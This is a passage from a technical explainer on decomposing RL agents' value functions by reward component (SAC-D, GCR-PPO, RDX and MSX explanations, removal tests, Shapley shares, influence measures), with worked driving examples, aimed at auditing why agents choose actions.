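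Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't arise when no action is worse for any task than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems. HRA's values can still be wrong in these problems, because each is computed as if its own component will control every later decision.

### From a few moves to a steering wheel

drQ finds the best next action by comparing the sums for all of them. This is easy with four moves, but a steering wheel has infinitely many angles. Actor-critic methods avoid the search because the actor supplies the next action. If every head uses that same action in its target, all the heads describe the same policy.

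MacGlashan and colleagues turn this into a three-step template for adapting an existing algorithm:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, but with that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add the weighted outputs together before using them to improve the actor.

They call their version of soft actor-critic SAC-D. Its extra head for the entropy bonus treats the bonus as a reward of

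$$r_{m+1}=-\gamma\,\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. It is larger when the actor chose an action to which it had given a low probability. The formula printed for SAC-D lacks the minus sign, but the target for ordinary SAC in the same paper has it, so anyone working from the pseudo-code should check this line.

SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because training tends to push an actor toward actions that a critic has overrated. With several heads, the lower estimate could be chosen separately for each head or by total. Suppose one critic predicts 8 for progress and −5 for collisions, a total of 3, and the other predicts 6 and −2, a total of 4. Taking the lower value for each head gives 6 and −5, a total of 1, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead uses all the values from the critic with the lower total, here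 8 and −5.

The last change is to train the heads with conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). The heads share most of one network, and each head's error produces a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the shared weights. If one head has very large errors, its gradient can dominate the others. CAGrad picks the update that most improves the head that improves least, while staying close to the average of all the gradients. In practice, it gave less weight to the heads with the largest errors. Only the critic uses CAGrad here, and the actor still learns from the plain weighted sum.

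SAC's actor picks its actions partly at random, and the heads describe that random policy. When MacGlashan and colleagues tested their agents, they turned the randomness off and always used the actor's average action. The heads therefore described a different policy from the one being tested, which is a milder form of drSARSA's problem. An auditor should check which version of the policy the agent is using.

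### The cost of extra heads

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three versions of their method with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks, most of which involve walking or running robots. They kept SAC's published settings to see whether a developer could add the heads to an existing agent without losing performance. The speeds are for one task, in which a two-legged robot moves through an obstacle course.

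| Version | Change | Score compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | – | 174 |
| SAC-D-Naive | Separate heads, lower value taken for each head | Clearly worse | – |
| SAC-D | One critic chosen by its total | Similar or slightly worse on most tasks, much worse on one | 142 |
| SAC-D-CAGrad | As SAC-D, with conflict-averse gradients | Slightly better overall, but more variable | 26 |

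SAC-D did much worse than ordinary SAC on one task, Ant, which uses a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end early, so the critic has few early endings to learn from. When one occurs, all future progress, control costs and survival rewards disappear at once, and every head has a large error. In ordinary SAC, the costs and gains partly cancel before the critic learns from them, which may be why it did better. Removing early endings from the task closed most of the gap between the two methods.

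CAGrad fixed the problem on Ant but made training nearly seven times slower than SAC, because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The team used a general-purpose solver and thought a different one might be faster. SAC-D without CAGrad was only 18% slower than SAC, so it seems sensible to try that first and add CAGrad if one head's errors are much larger than the others'.

These scores show how well the agents performed, not how accurate their heads were.

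### Heads that value only states

Many agents have no action values to split. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm, usually trains a critic that estimates only the *state value* *V(s)*, the expected return from a state when the policy chooses every action. Developers can also give this critic several heads, whose estimates still add up to *V(s)*. But a state value averages over the actions the policy might take next, so it gives no separate value for an action the agent rejected.

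What the heads can provide is an *advantage* for each component, which estimates how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's average. In its simplest form, this is

$$\delta_t^{c}=r_t^{c}+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})-V_c(s_t)$$

The first two terms are the reward and the discounted value of the next state. The last is the head's earlier prediction. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) calculate a smoother version that combines these terms over several steps, with less weight on later ones.

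The first debris example shows how an advantage differs from a comparison between two actions. Swerving had values of 6 for progress and −1 for collisions, and keeping the lane had 7 and −4. Suppose the policy swerves 80% of the time. The state values are then 6.2 and −1.6, so swerving has an advantage of −0.2 for progress and +0.6 for collisions. The direct differences between the two actions were −1 and +3, five times as large. With two actions, and *p* as the probability of the chosen one,

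$$A_c(s,a)=(1-p)\,\big[Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,b)\big]$$

If the policy swerves 99% of the time, the advantages shrink to −0.01 and +0.03. The bars almost vanish even though the swerve matters as much as before, so an auditor could easily mistake the policy's near-certainty for indifference.

With more than two actions, an advantage compares the chosen action with a mixture of all of them, so it can't show whether swerving had a higher safety value than braking. An advantage from a single run also includes luck, such as a gust of wind after the swerve. If a simulator can return to the same state, the auditor can force the rejected action, let the policy continue, and average the component returns over many runs. These averages estimate the missing action values without any change to the critic.

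Munn and colleagues built their multi-head critic to improve robot training, not to explain the robots' behavior. PPO usually normalizes advantages, and normalizing each component separately would erase the differences in scale between them. The team therefore subtracts each component's average and divides every component by the standard deviation of their sum. This preserves the components' relative scale, but subtracting the average can change the sign of a small advantage, so an auditor should record the advantages before they are normalized.

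Their method, GCR-PPO, then calculates a separate gradient for the actor from each component. It divides the components into tasks, such as running forward, and regularisers, such as a penalty for using too much force. If a regulariser's gradient points partly against a task's gradient, the method removes the opposing part. Suppose the task's gradient is (1, 0) and the regulariser's is (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on the task. Removing the opposing part changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1).

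Across 13 standard robot tasks, GCR-PPO scored higher than PPO on 10, with an average gain of 4.6%. The improvement was statistically significant on four tasks, and GCR-PPO was significantly worse on one. It tended to help more where the gradients conflicted more often. The slowest task took 54% longer to train, and nearly all of the extra time went to the work on the gradients.

The multi-head critic on its own is the more relevant version for an auditor. It gained 2.1% on the standard tasks but lost 12% on two custom sets of tasks with added style objectives, such as stride length. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also gives PPO a separate value branch and advantage for each component, and presents finer-grained values as helpful for learning. Munn and colleagues' result suggests that the benefit depends on the task, so a developer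 who adds heads purely for an audit should compare the agent's performance with and without them.

Removing conflicts also complicates the explanation. The value heads can still predict the policy's returns correctly, but the actor no longer learns from the plain sum of the components. A penalty for excessive force may have a large weight in the reward and a large bar on the chart, even if the method removed much of its effect on the actor wherever it opposed the task. The auditor therefore needs both the reward weights and a record of what the method removed.

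In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) train the same kind of critic for image generators, using several rewards, including how well a picture matches its prompt and how much people are likely to prefer it. A single value head slowed progress because the rewards differ in scale, so they gave each reward its own head on a shared network. These heads predict the finished picture's scores from an unfinished, noisy one. Like the robot's heads, they value only states, so they can't directly compare a step the generator took with one it didn't.

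### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on how the agent picks its actions:

| How the agent acts | Suitable training | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest sum, from a short list | drQ, or drDQN with a neural network | The theorem covers only tables |
| Keeps exploring after training | drSARSA | The values are wrong if exploration later stops |
| Uses an actor, with a critic that values actions | SAC-D or the same template | The values describe the actor with its randomness on |
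| Uses an actor, with a critic that values only states | One state-value head and one advantage per component | Comparing untried actions needs a simulator |

HRA isn't in the table because its values describe no single policy. It may still suit a developer who cares only about fast learning.

An auditor who also needs to know when each reward will arrive can use the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which learns a separate forecast for each future time step. The method can also learn about actions the agent doesn't prefer, so the auditor can compare two options step by step. But it needs many more forecasts, one for each component at each step.

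A critic with several outputs isn't necessarily suitable for an audit. *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (Capone, Falorsi and colleagues, 2026) splits a SAC critic into parts that the network learns, so that a simulated robot can adapt quickly to a new direction. Changing the weights on the parts steers the robot in predictable ways. But the parts don't correspond to named rewards such as progress or energy use, so they can't show which of these favoured an action.

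If an agent already in use has only one value head, or none, the auditor can keep its policy fixed, run it many times while recording each reward component, and train new heads on the results. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for the landing reward alone, fitting new value models to 2,000 recorded runs of a trained Lunar Lander agent. Some runs should start with an action the policy would normally reject, or the new heads will have little data on the alternatives. The new heads can predict what the policy's choices lead to, but they can't show which estimates shaped the policy, because they weren't used to train it.

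## Explaining one choice against an alternative

Once an agent has value heads that describe its own policy, an auditor can compare the action it took with one it rejected. Suppose a car comes up behind a tractor and waits instead of overtaking. With made-up component values, already multiplied by their weights, the comparison looks like this:

| Component | Wait | Overtake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
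| Progress | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Comfort | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Energy | −1.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Rules | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Composite | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The rules component includes a penalty for holding up traffic, which is why waiting does slightly worse on it.

The "Difference" column, without its last row, is the reward difference explanation (RDX). For two actions *a* and *b* in state *s*, it has one entry per component:

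$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=w_i\big[Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b)\big]$$

Positive entries favor waiting, and negative entries favor overtaking. They add up to the difference between the two composite values, which is 1 here. The largest entry in magnitude, progress, favors overtaking, but the car waited, so the tallest bar on the chart doesn't explain the choice.

### The fewest reasons that settle it

Five bars are easy to read, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point to an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten parts. For such cases they propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the critical reasons on each side. An auditor can compute it in four steps:

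1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. For waiting, this is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.
2. Add advantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds that figure. Collisions give 3, which is too little, and comfort brings the total to 5. These two are the critical advantages.
3. Leave out the smaller of them. This gives 5 − 2 = 3, an advantage that is just too small.
4. Add disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds 3. Progress alone gives 4, so it is the critical disadvantage.

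The car waited because a lower risk of collision and a smoother ride together outweighed the advantages of overtaking. Both were needed, because the collision advantage of 3 alone would not have made up for the 4 lost in progress.

Formally, let *d* be the total disadvantage, and let *M* range over sets of components. Then

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_M |M|\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i>d$$

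$$v=\sum_{i\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_i$$

$$\text{MSX}^-=\arg\min_M |M|\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in M}(-\Delta_i)>v$$

Ties between equally small sets go to the one with the largest total, then to the first in alphabetical order. Adding the largest advantages first always finds a smallest set, because no *k* advantages have a higher total than the *k* largest.

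The definition has a gap when the chosen action is better on every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are then empty, which would show that the agent considers the action better in all respects. But *d* is then 0, and the empty set's sum, also 0, is not greater than *d*. Under the strict inequality, MSX⁺ therefore contains the largest advantage, and no set qualifies as MSX⁻. Software should treat this case separately and report that the action had no disadvantages.

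A component can be necessary to the MSX without being necessary to the agent's choice. Suppose three components each favour an action by 3, and the total disadvantage is 5. The MSX lists two of the three, chosen alphabetically, and both are needed to exceed 5. But removing any one of the three components would not change the action, as in the debris example with the near-miss penalty.

The list can also change abruptly. If the comfort difference were 1.4 instead of 2, the car would still wait, by a margin of 0.4. But collisions and comfort would total 4.4, less than the 4.5 needed, so energy would join the critical advantages. Rules would then have to join progress on the other side. An error of 0.6 in one estimate would therefore expand the list from three components to all five, while the bar chart would look nearly the same. It therefore seems wise to keep the full RDX on file and use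 the MSX as its summary.

### Gopher and Lunar Lander

In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling in its holes. Lu and colleagues use an RDX in their work on causal state distillation to explain why their agent moved left instead of moving left and striking at the same time:

| Component | Left | Left and strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
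| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Composite | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

The differences between the actions' values show that nearly all of the preference comes from the gopher component, where the gap is about half of the 0.8 points for one hit. The values for moving left alone would suggest that both objectives matter about equally. The team proposes that the agent was running into position for an upward strike that would earn both rewards. The RDX is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it contains no information about later moves. The component names are also less reliable than in the car example, because the team assigned them by hand after training.

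In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the craft was close to the pad. They expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) consisted mainly of two shaping rewards, for low speed and for being near the pad. The rewards for the actual task hardly affected the decision. The team reports that this was generally true at other decision points, but doesn't give a count. An agent that follows its shaping rewards this closely may do the wrong thing wherever maximizing them doesn't lead to a safe landing.

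Part of this result may have a less worrying explanation. Each component value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after the action. A good pilot can skip one engine burst and still land safely, so the landing bonus appears in the values of both actions and cancels out when they are compared. The shaping rewards respond to small changes in speed and position, so their differences remain. If so, an auditor can learn a lot from the finding about single steps, but less about why the agent lands at all. To learn that, the auditor would need to compare the agent's usual policy with a longer departure from it, such as leaving the engine off for several seconds.

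### Which alternative to compare

The car's decision to wait also looks different beside another option. Suppose it could have turned onto a longer side road:

| Component | Wait | Side road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Collisions | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Comfort | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Energy | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Rules | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Composite | 0.5 | −2.5 | +3 |

Progress was the critical disadvantage of waiting compared with overtaking, but here it is the critical advantage, and collisions play no part. Both explanations are correct. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of trained agents, makes the general point that the rejected alternative, which philosophers call the foil, determines which causes explain the choice.

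People rarely name the alternative when they ask why something happened. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how listeners infer it. About 50 people read 15 short stories, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and picked the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of similar size read the same stories and judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted which alternative people picked, accounting for 67% of the variation, compared with 37% for similarity and 33% for what might happen next.

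The agent's second-best action can be a poor choice of alternative. For a car that can steer at any angle, the runner-up might be the same manoeuvre with the wheel turned half a degree further. That is very similar to what happened, but hardly anyone who asked "Why did it wait?" would have it in mind. Software that guesses the alternative from the question can also get it wrong. Besch and Gerstenberg tested four language models on this task. Llama-3.1-70B matched people best, picking their most common answer in 12 of the 15 stories, while GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to print the alternative next to the explanation so that the reader can ask for a different one.

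When a question doesn't name an alternative, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) combines the explanations for all the valid alternatives, so the answer includes every factor that explains the choice against at least one of them. (BDI agents are programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) For the waiting car, the answer would list collisions, comfort and progress as critical advantages. But progress is also the critical disadvantage of waiting compared with overtaking, so a combined list could confuse readers unless it shows which comparison each reason came from.

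Lu and colleagues use another rule in their robot study. They compare the chosen action with the action that each component would have picked by itself. A robot arm had to pick up cubes, not bowls, and preferred some colours to others. It chose a point on a blue cube:

| Point | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Colour's favourite: blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
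| Shape's favourite: red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The chosen point beat colour's favourite because of shape (+0.09) and beat shape's favourite because of colour (+0.54). These comparisons are useful in an audit because they show what each objective lost to the others. An auditor should also recompute the differences, because they can be misreported. The team gave them to a language model to put into words, but the printed prompt has −0.09 where +0.09 is correct, and −0.279 where the values give −0.229. With the wrong sign, the chosen point would be worse than colour's favourite on both components despite its higher total. Checking that the differences add up to the gap between the totals would catch both errors.

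An alternative can also last longer than one action. TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, lets a user hold a different action for an interval, ask for "more conservative" behaviour, or replace the controller. It produces conservative behaviour by moving each setting only part of the way, for example 30%, from its previous value towards the agent's choice. Ordinary component values assume a single different action, so the system runs a simulator for these cases instead.

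This helped explain why, in their water-tank task, one tank's level first moved away from its target. The team simulated the opposite behaviour for 200 seconds and then returned control to the agent. The first tank improved at once, but the second got worse, and overall control suffered. This kind of comparison could also test the less worrying interpretation of Lunar Lander. Simulated outcomes are easier to follow when readers can see them, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows the component bars for both actions next to the paths each produces.

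### When the rewards arrive

A component value adds up everything from the next second to the distant future. Splitting the differences for waiting and overtaking by time could give this:

| Component | Next 5 seconds | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Collisions | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Comfort | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Energy | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Rules | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Composite | +6 | −5 | +1 |

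The collision bar showed an advantage of 3 for waiting. The new columns split this into a risk worth 4 that waiting avoids now and a risk worth 1 that it brings back later, because the car is still predicted to overtake once the road is clearer. An auditor can then ask whether the road is likely to become clearer.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, build this kind of split into the agent. For each action, the network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next *N* steps, plus one figure for everything after that. The predictions add up to the ordinary action value. The learning rule relies on the fact that a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next action. If $q_k$ is the prediction for *k* steps ahead and $q_N$ covers the rest, the targets are

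$$q_0\leftarrow r,\qquad q_k\leftarrow\gamma\,q_{k-1}(s',a'),\qquad q_N\leftarrow\gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\big]$$

where the middle rule applies for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, and *a′* is the action with the highest total in the next state.

Their simplest example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the predictions are:

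| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points, and the drone chooses to go down only because the coins come sooner. A chart by component would show 3.52 for coins against 3.26 for treasure, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the drone values coins more.

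Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to make these predictions. The new agents scored about as well as the originals, and their total values were close to the originals'. Training was about 10% slower. These results support the total values more than the individual predictions, for which the team mostly offers examples that look sensible. The explanations also describe the retrained agents, and the originals might have chosen differently in the same states.

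One example, from the submarine game Seaquest, compares firing with doing nothing (though the plot's caption names the actions as left and right). The difference in estimated value had a spike in favour of firing, then a spike in favour of waiting, and then stayed near zero. This is probably because an agent that waited would fire a moment later and collect the same reward. A single bar for points would show only a small difference, because the two spikes nearly cancel.

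*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* predicts events as well as rewards. It leaves the agent's policy unchanged and trains separate predictors for the probability of each event at each future step. The predictors first learn totals over the next one, two, three or more steps, and subtracting each total from the next gives the forecast for a single step. If each event has a fixed reward, multiplying the probabilities by the rewards splits the value by both component and time.

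In the test, a simulated taxi earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which still uses fuel. In one state, the taxi preferred going south to going east. Going south would most likely lead to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but had a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first, but had a similar risk of running out at step 5. In a component chart, these risks would largely cancel and leave a small bar for fuel failure. An auditor could miss that both options were dangerous, which is probably the most important fact about the decision.

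The taxi's world was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. Across the states from 10,000 episodes, the forecasts' mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event. The largest individual errors were much higher, and for some events they were far higher for rejected actions than for chosen ones. For the event "move", the largest error averaged 0.28 across ten runs for chosen actions and 0.78 for rejected ones. For drop-offs, the figures were 0.12 and 0.44. Every comparison relies on a forecast for a rejected action, so a low average error isn't enough reason to trust the explanation of a particular decision.

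## Finding which objective changed the choice

An objective can have a large value, or strongly favour an action, without changing what the agent does. Suppose the car behind the tractor also earns a reward for staying on mapped roads, worth 100 whether it waits or overtakes. The composite value of waiting rises from 0.5 to 100.5, and that of overtaking from −0.5 to 99.5. The new component makes up nearly all of the car's expected reward, but the car still waits because waiting remains 1 higher than overtaking.

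### Removing one component

The most direct test is to delete a component from the sum and see whether a different action now scores highest. For component *i*, the auditor compares

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_j w_jQ_j(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a^*_{\neg i}=\arg\max_a\sum_{j\neq i}w_jQ_j(s,a)$$

If the two actions differ, component *i* changed the choice. For the waiting car, with its options of overtaking or taking the side road, the sums are:

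| Component removed | Wait | Overtake | Side road | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Wait |
| Progress | −4.5 | −9.5 | −5.5 | Wait |
| Collisions | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Overtake |
| Comfort | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Overtake |
| Energy | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Rules | 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | Wait |

Removing collisions or comfort reverses the choice, but removing energy, progress or rules does not. With only two actions, removing a component reverses the choice when its difference is larger than the chosen action's overall lead. Waiting leads overtaking by 1, which is less than the differences for collisions (3) and comfort (2) but more than that for energy (0.5). The auditor should still test every available action, because removing a component can give the highest total to an action that nobody had thought to compare.

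Comparing the differences with each other isn't enough to show which objective changed the choice. In the Gopher example, Lu and colleagues conclude that the gopher influenced the agent's move because its difference (+0.396) was larger than the ground's (−0.047). The removal test supports the same conclusion for these two actions, since without the gopher component the other action scores 0.047 higher. But if the ground's difference had been +0.047, the gopher's would still have been larger, and removing it would not have changed the choice.

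### When either objective would have been enough

Suppose an action is better than its alternative by 3 for safety and by 3 for legality, but worse by 2 for progress, so it leads by 4 overall. Removing either safety or legality reduces the lead to 1, which doesn't change the choice. Removing both makes the action lose by 2. An auditor who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither safety nor legality mattered, even though together they determined the choice.

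Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so a simple removal test finds that nobody caused the victory. They therefore also count a vote as a cause if it would become decisive after some other votes changed. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the voter's degree of responsibility is

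$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. Among the components, safety and legality each have a responsibility of 1/2, because removing one makes the other decisive. Collisions and comfort each have a responsibility of 1 for the car's decision to wait. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

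To find the smallest group of components whose removal reverses the choice between two actions, an auditor can add up the chosen action's advantages, largest first, until the total exceeds its lead. Here the lead is 4, and safety and legality contribute 3 each, so both must be removed. The minimal sufficient explanation is calculated differently and would list only one of them.

The Shapley value can turn these joint effects into one number per component. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so each party's share of the voting power is one third. The paper uses the method to explain the effect of state features, such as a vehicle's speed, but it also works for reward components.

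The auditor first has to decide what to share out. Sharing out the difference in composite value adds nothing, because each component contributes the same amount in whatever order the auditor adds them, and its share is just its entry in the RDX. A more informative approach is to share out the choice itself. Each combination of components scores 1 if the chosen action would win on those components alone, and 0 if it would lose or tie. For waiting against overtaking, this gives:

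| Component | Difference | Share of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | +3 | 0.62 |
| Comfort | +2 | 0.62 |
| Energy | +0.5 | 0.20 |
| Rules | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Progress | −4 | −0.38 |

The shares add up to 1, apart from rounding. Collisions and comfort differ in size but have equal shares, like the parties with 49 and 2 seats, because waiting outweighs progress only when both are included. Energy's share comes entirely from orders in which it is added first, when even a tiny advantage decides the choice. That share is hard to defend as an explanation of a decision in which all five components were present, so it seems better to report the smallest reversing group first and the shares only as a supplement.

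Shapley values also take more calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of items. Five components have 32 combinations, and twenty have about a million. Evaluating that many is manageable if each combination only requires adding up existing component values, but not if each requires training a new agent.

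### Influence on continuous actions

The removal test is less useful for a steering wheel, because removing almost any component would move the best angle slightly. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how far the action moves. Their ideal definition compares two optimal policies, one for the full reward and one for the reward without component *i*:

$$I_i^*(s)=\lVert\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\rVert_2$$

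Calculating this would mean training a new agent for every component, so they make two approximations. One is to keep the existing component values and measure the distance between the two best actions from the removal test, $a^*$ with the component and $a^*_{\neg i}$ without it:

$$I_i^{\pi}(s)=\lVert a^*-a^*_{\neg i}\rVert_2$$

The other approximation avoids searching through infinitely many actions. It replaces each search with one small step, of size λ, from the actor's current action $\bar a$ in the direction that increases the value fastest. Both steps start from the same action, so the starting point cancels out and leaves

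$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{\bar a}Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\rVert_2=\lambda\,\lVert w_i\nabla_{\bar a}Q_i^{\pi}(s,\bar a)\rVert_2$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\neg i}$ is the composite value without component *i*. The last step holds because the two sums differ only by that component. Influence is therefore the steepness of one component's value around the chosen action. A component worth 100 for every action is flat, so its influence is zero. To compare components, the team divides each one's influence by the total, which gives its fractional influence:

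$$\hat I_i(s)=\frac{I_i(s)}{\sum_j I_j(s)}$$

The gradient version is quick to calculate, but it can give a different answer from the comparison of best actions. Suppose a steering angle *a* has a progress value of −*a*² and a collision value of −4(*a* − 10)², so the best angle is 8. Removing the collision value moves the best angle to 0, four times as far as removing the progress value, which moves it to 10. But the gradient version gives each component a fractional influence of 50%, because their slopes at 8 are −16 and +16.

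At a peak of the composite value, the components' slopes cancel, so no component can have a fractional influence above 50%. A higher figure means that the actor's action is not at such a peak, perhaps because training is unfinished or a control has reached its limit.

Influence also depends only on actions close to the chosen one. If a car swerves well clear of debris, turning the wheel one degree further may not change the collision risk. The collision penalty then has no influence by this measure, although without it the car might drive straight into the debris. For choices like this, an auditor can score a few hundred possible steering angles with and without the collision penalty and compare the best angle from each set of scores.

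### The lander and the walking robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tracked fractional influence during one run of a trained two-legged robot on the obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points. At one, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and the falling penalty dominated until the robot steadied itself. At the other, the robot got stuck and the penalty remained dominant. They took this to mean that the agent preferred standing still to falling, and suggested that more exploration might help if the obstacle was passable.

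For Lunar Lander, the researchers averaged each component's influence over ten training runs. The crash penalty had a large influence at the start of training and less later, which suggests that the agents learned to avoid crashing first. The landing reward hardly affected decisions at first. Several other components never had much influence, and the researchers suggest that these may be unnecessary or need more attention. An auditor should be careful about dropping them, because an average can hide a component that matters only in rare emergencies, such as the falling penalty at the edge of the pit.

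The team also used influence to find out why the walking robot was slow to learn. An untrained robot is far more likely to fall than to walk. Early in training, the falling penalty dominated the agent's decisions, and the forward component had near-zero value estimates and returns. The agent had learned to stand still, which avoided falling but kept it from discovering how to walk.

To test this diagnosis, the researchers started the falling penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Forward progress had the most influence from early on, and the robots moved significantly further during the first 200,000 training updates than robots trained with a constant weight, with ten training runs in each group. This is better evidence than the influence chart alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as expected. The schedule mainly sped up learning,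 since the agents eventually learned good policies without it.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check the schedule first. The paper gives the weight after *t* updates as

$$w_{\text{failure}}(t)=\tanh\big(0.0004\,|t-100|_+\big)$$

where $|x|_+$ is 0.01 if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise. This formula starts the weight at about 0.000004 and raises it to 0.96 after about 5,100 updates. The text describes a start at 0.01 and a weight close to 1 after a million updates.

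### Three meanings of "without this objective"

An auditor who asks what the car would have done without the collision penalty could mean three different things:

| The agent ignores the penalty | What existing value heads can show |
|---|---|
| At this decision only | Which action it would take and what it would expect to follow |
| At this and every later decision | Which action it would take in each state, but not the long-term results |
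| Throughout training | Neither its actions nor their results |

Ordinary value heads fit the one-decision question exactly, because each component value assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after the action. The football model in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* fits it too. The model learns its values from the actions players took next in 95 matches, so its rankings under new weights assume that everyone then plays as usual.

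If the agent ignores the component from now on, its first action is the same as in the one-decision test, but its later behaviour can differ. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, tried both kinds of change in Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. They trained an agent with weight only on winning, while a separate head learned the value of successful lies. For the one-decision test, they recorded the agent's actions in 5,000 games and calculated what it would have done in the same situations with other weights on lying.

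They also let the agent play 5,000 new games at each of several weights from −5 to 5, so that every changed action affected what happened next. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies and it won less often. Negative weights reduced lying to almost zero with little effect on its win rate. With a weight of zero, as in training, the agent still lied, presumably because lying can help a player win even when it isn't directly rewarded.

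In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of change. If the component values are exact, an agent that always takes the best action under the new weights will do at least as well by those weights as the old policy would have. It may still do much worse than an agent trained for the new weights. Their limit on this shortfall grows with the change in the weights and can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards no larger than 1 and a removed component with a weight of 1, the limit is 200, while the component can be worth at most 100.

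A retrained agent can also make a different choice at the first decision. Suppose a car can take a short road with a narrow gap or a long road without one. The agent drives carefully and would turn back at the gap, so progress is worth 3 on the short road and 7 on the long one. Collisions are worth −1 on both. Removing the collision component leaves the long road ahead by 7 to 3, so the penalty appears to have had no effect under the removal test. But an agent trained without the penalty would drive through the gap. Progress on the short road might then be worth 10, and the agent would choose that road.

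In this example, the collision penalty makes the agent turn back later, which changes the progress values and so affects the choice. The RDX shows no difference for collisions, and the removal test cannot detect the effect. MacGlashan and colleagues' ideal definition of influence would include it, because it compares newly optimised policies. Both of their approximations would miss it, because they rely on the existing component values.

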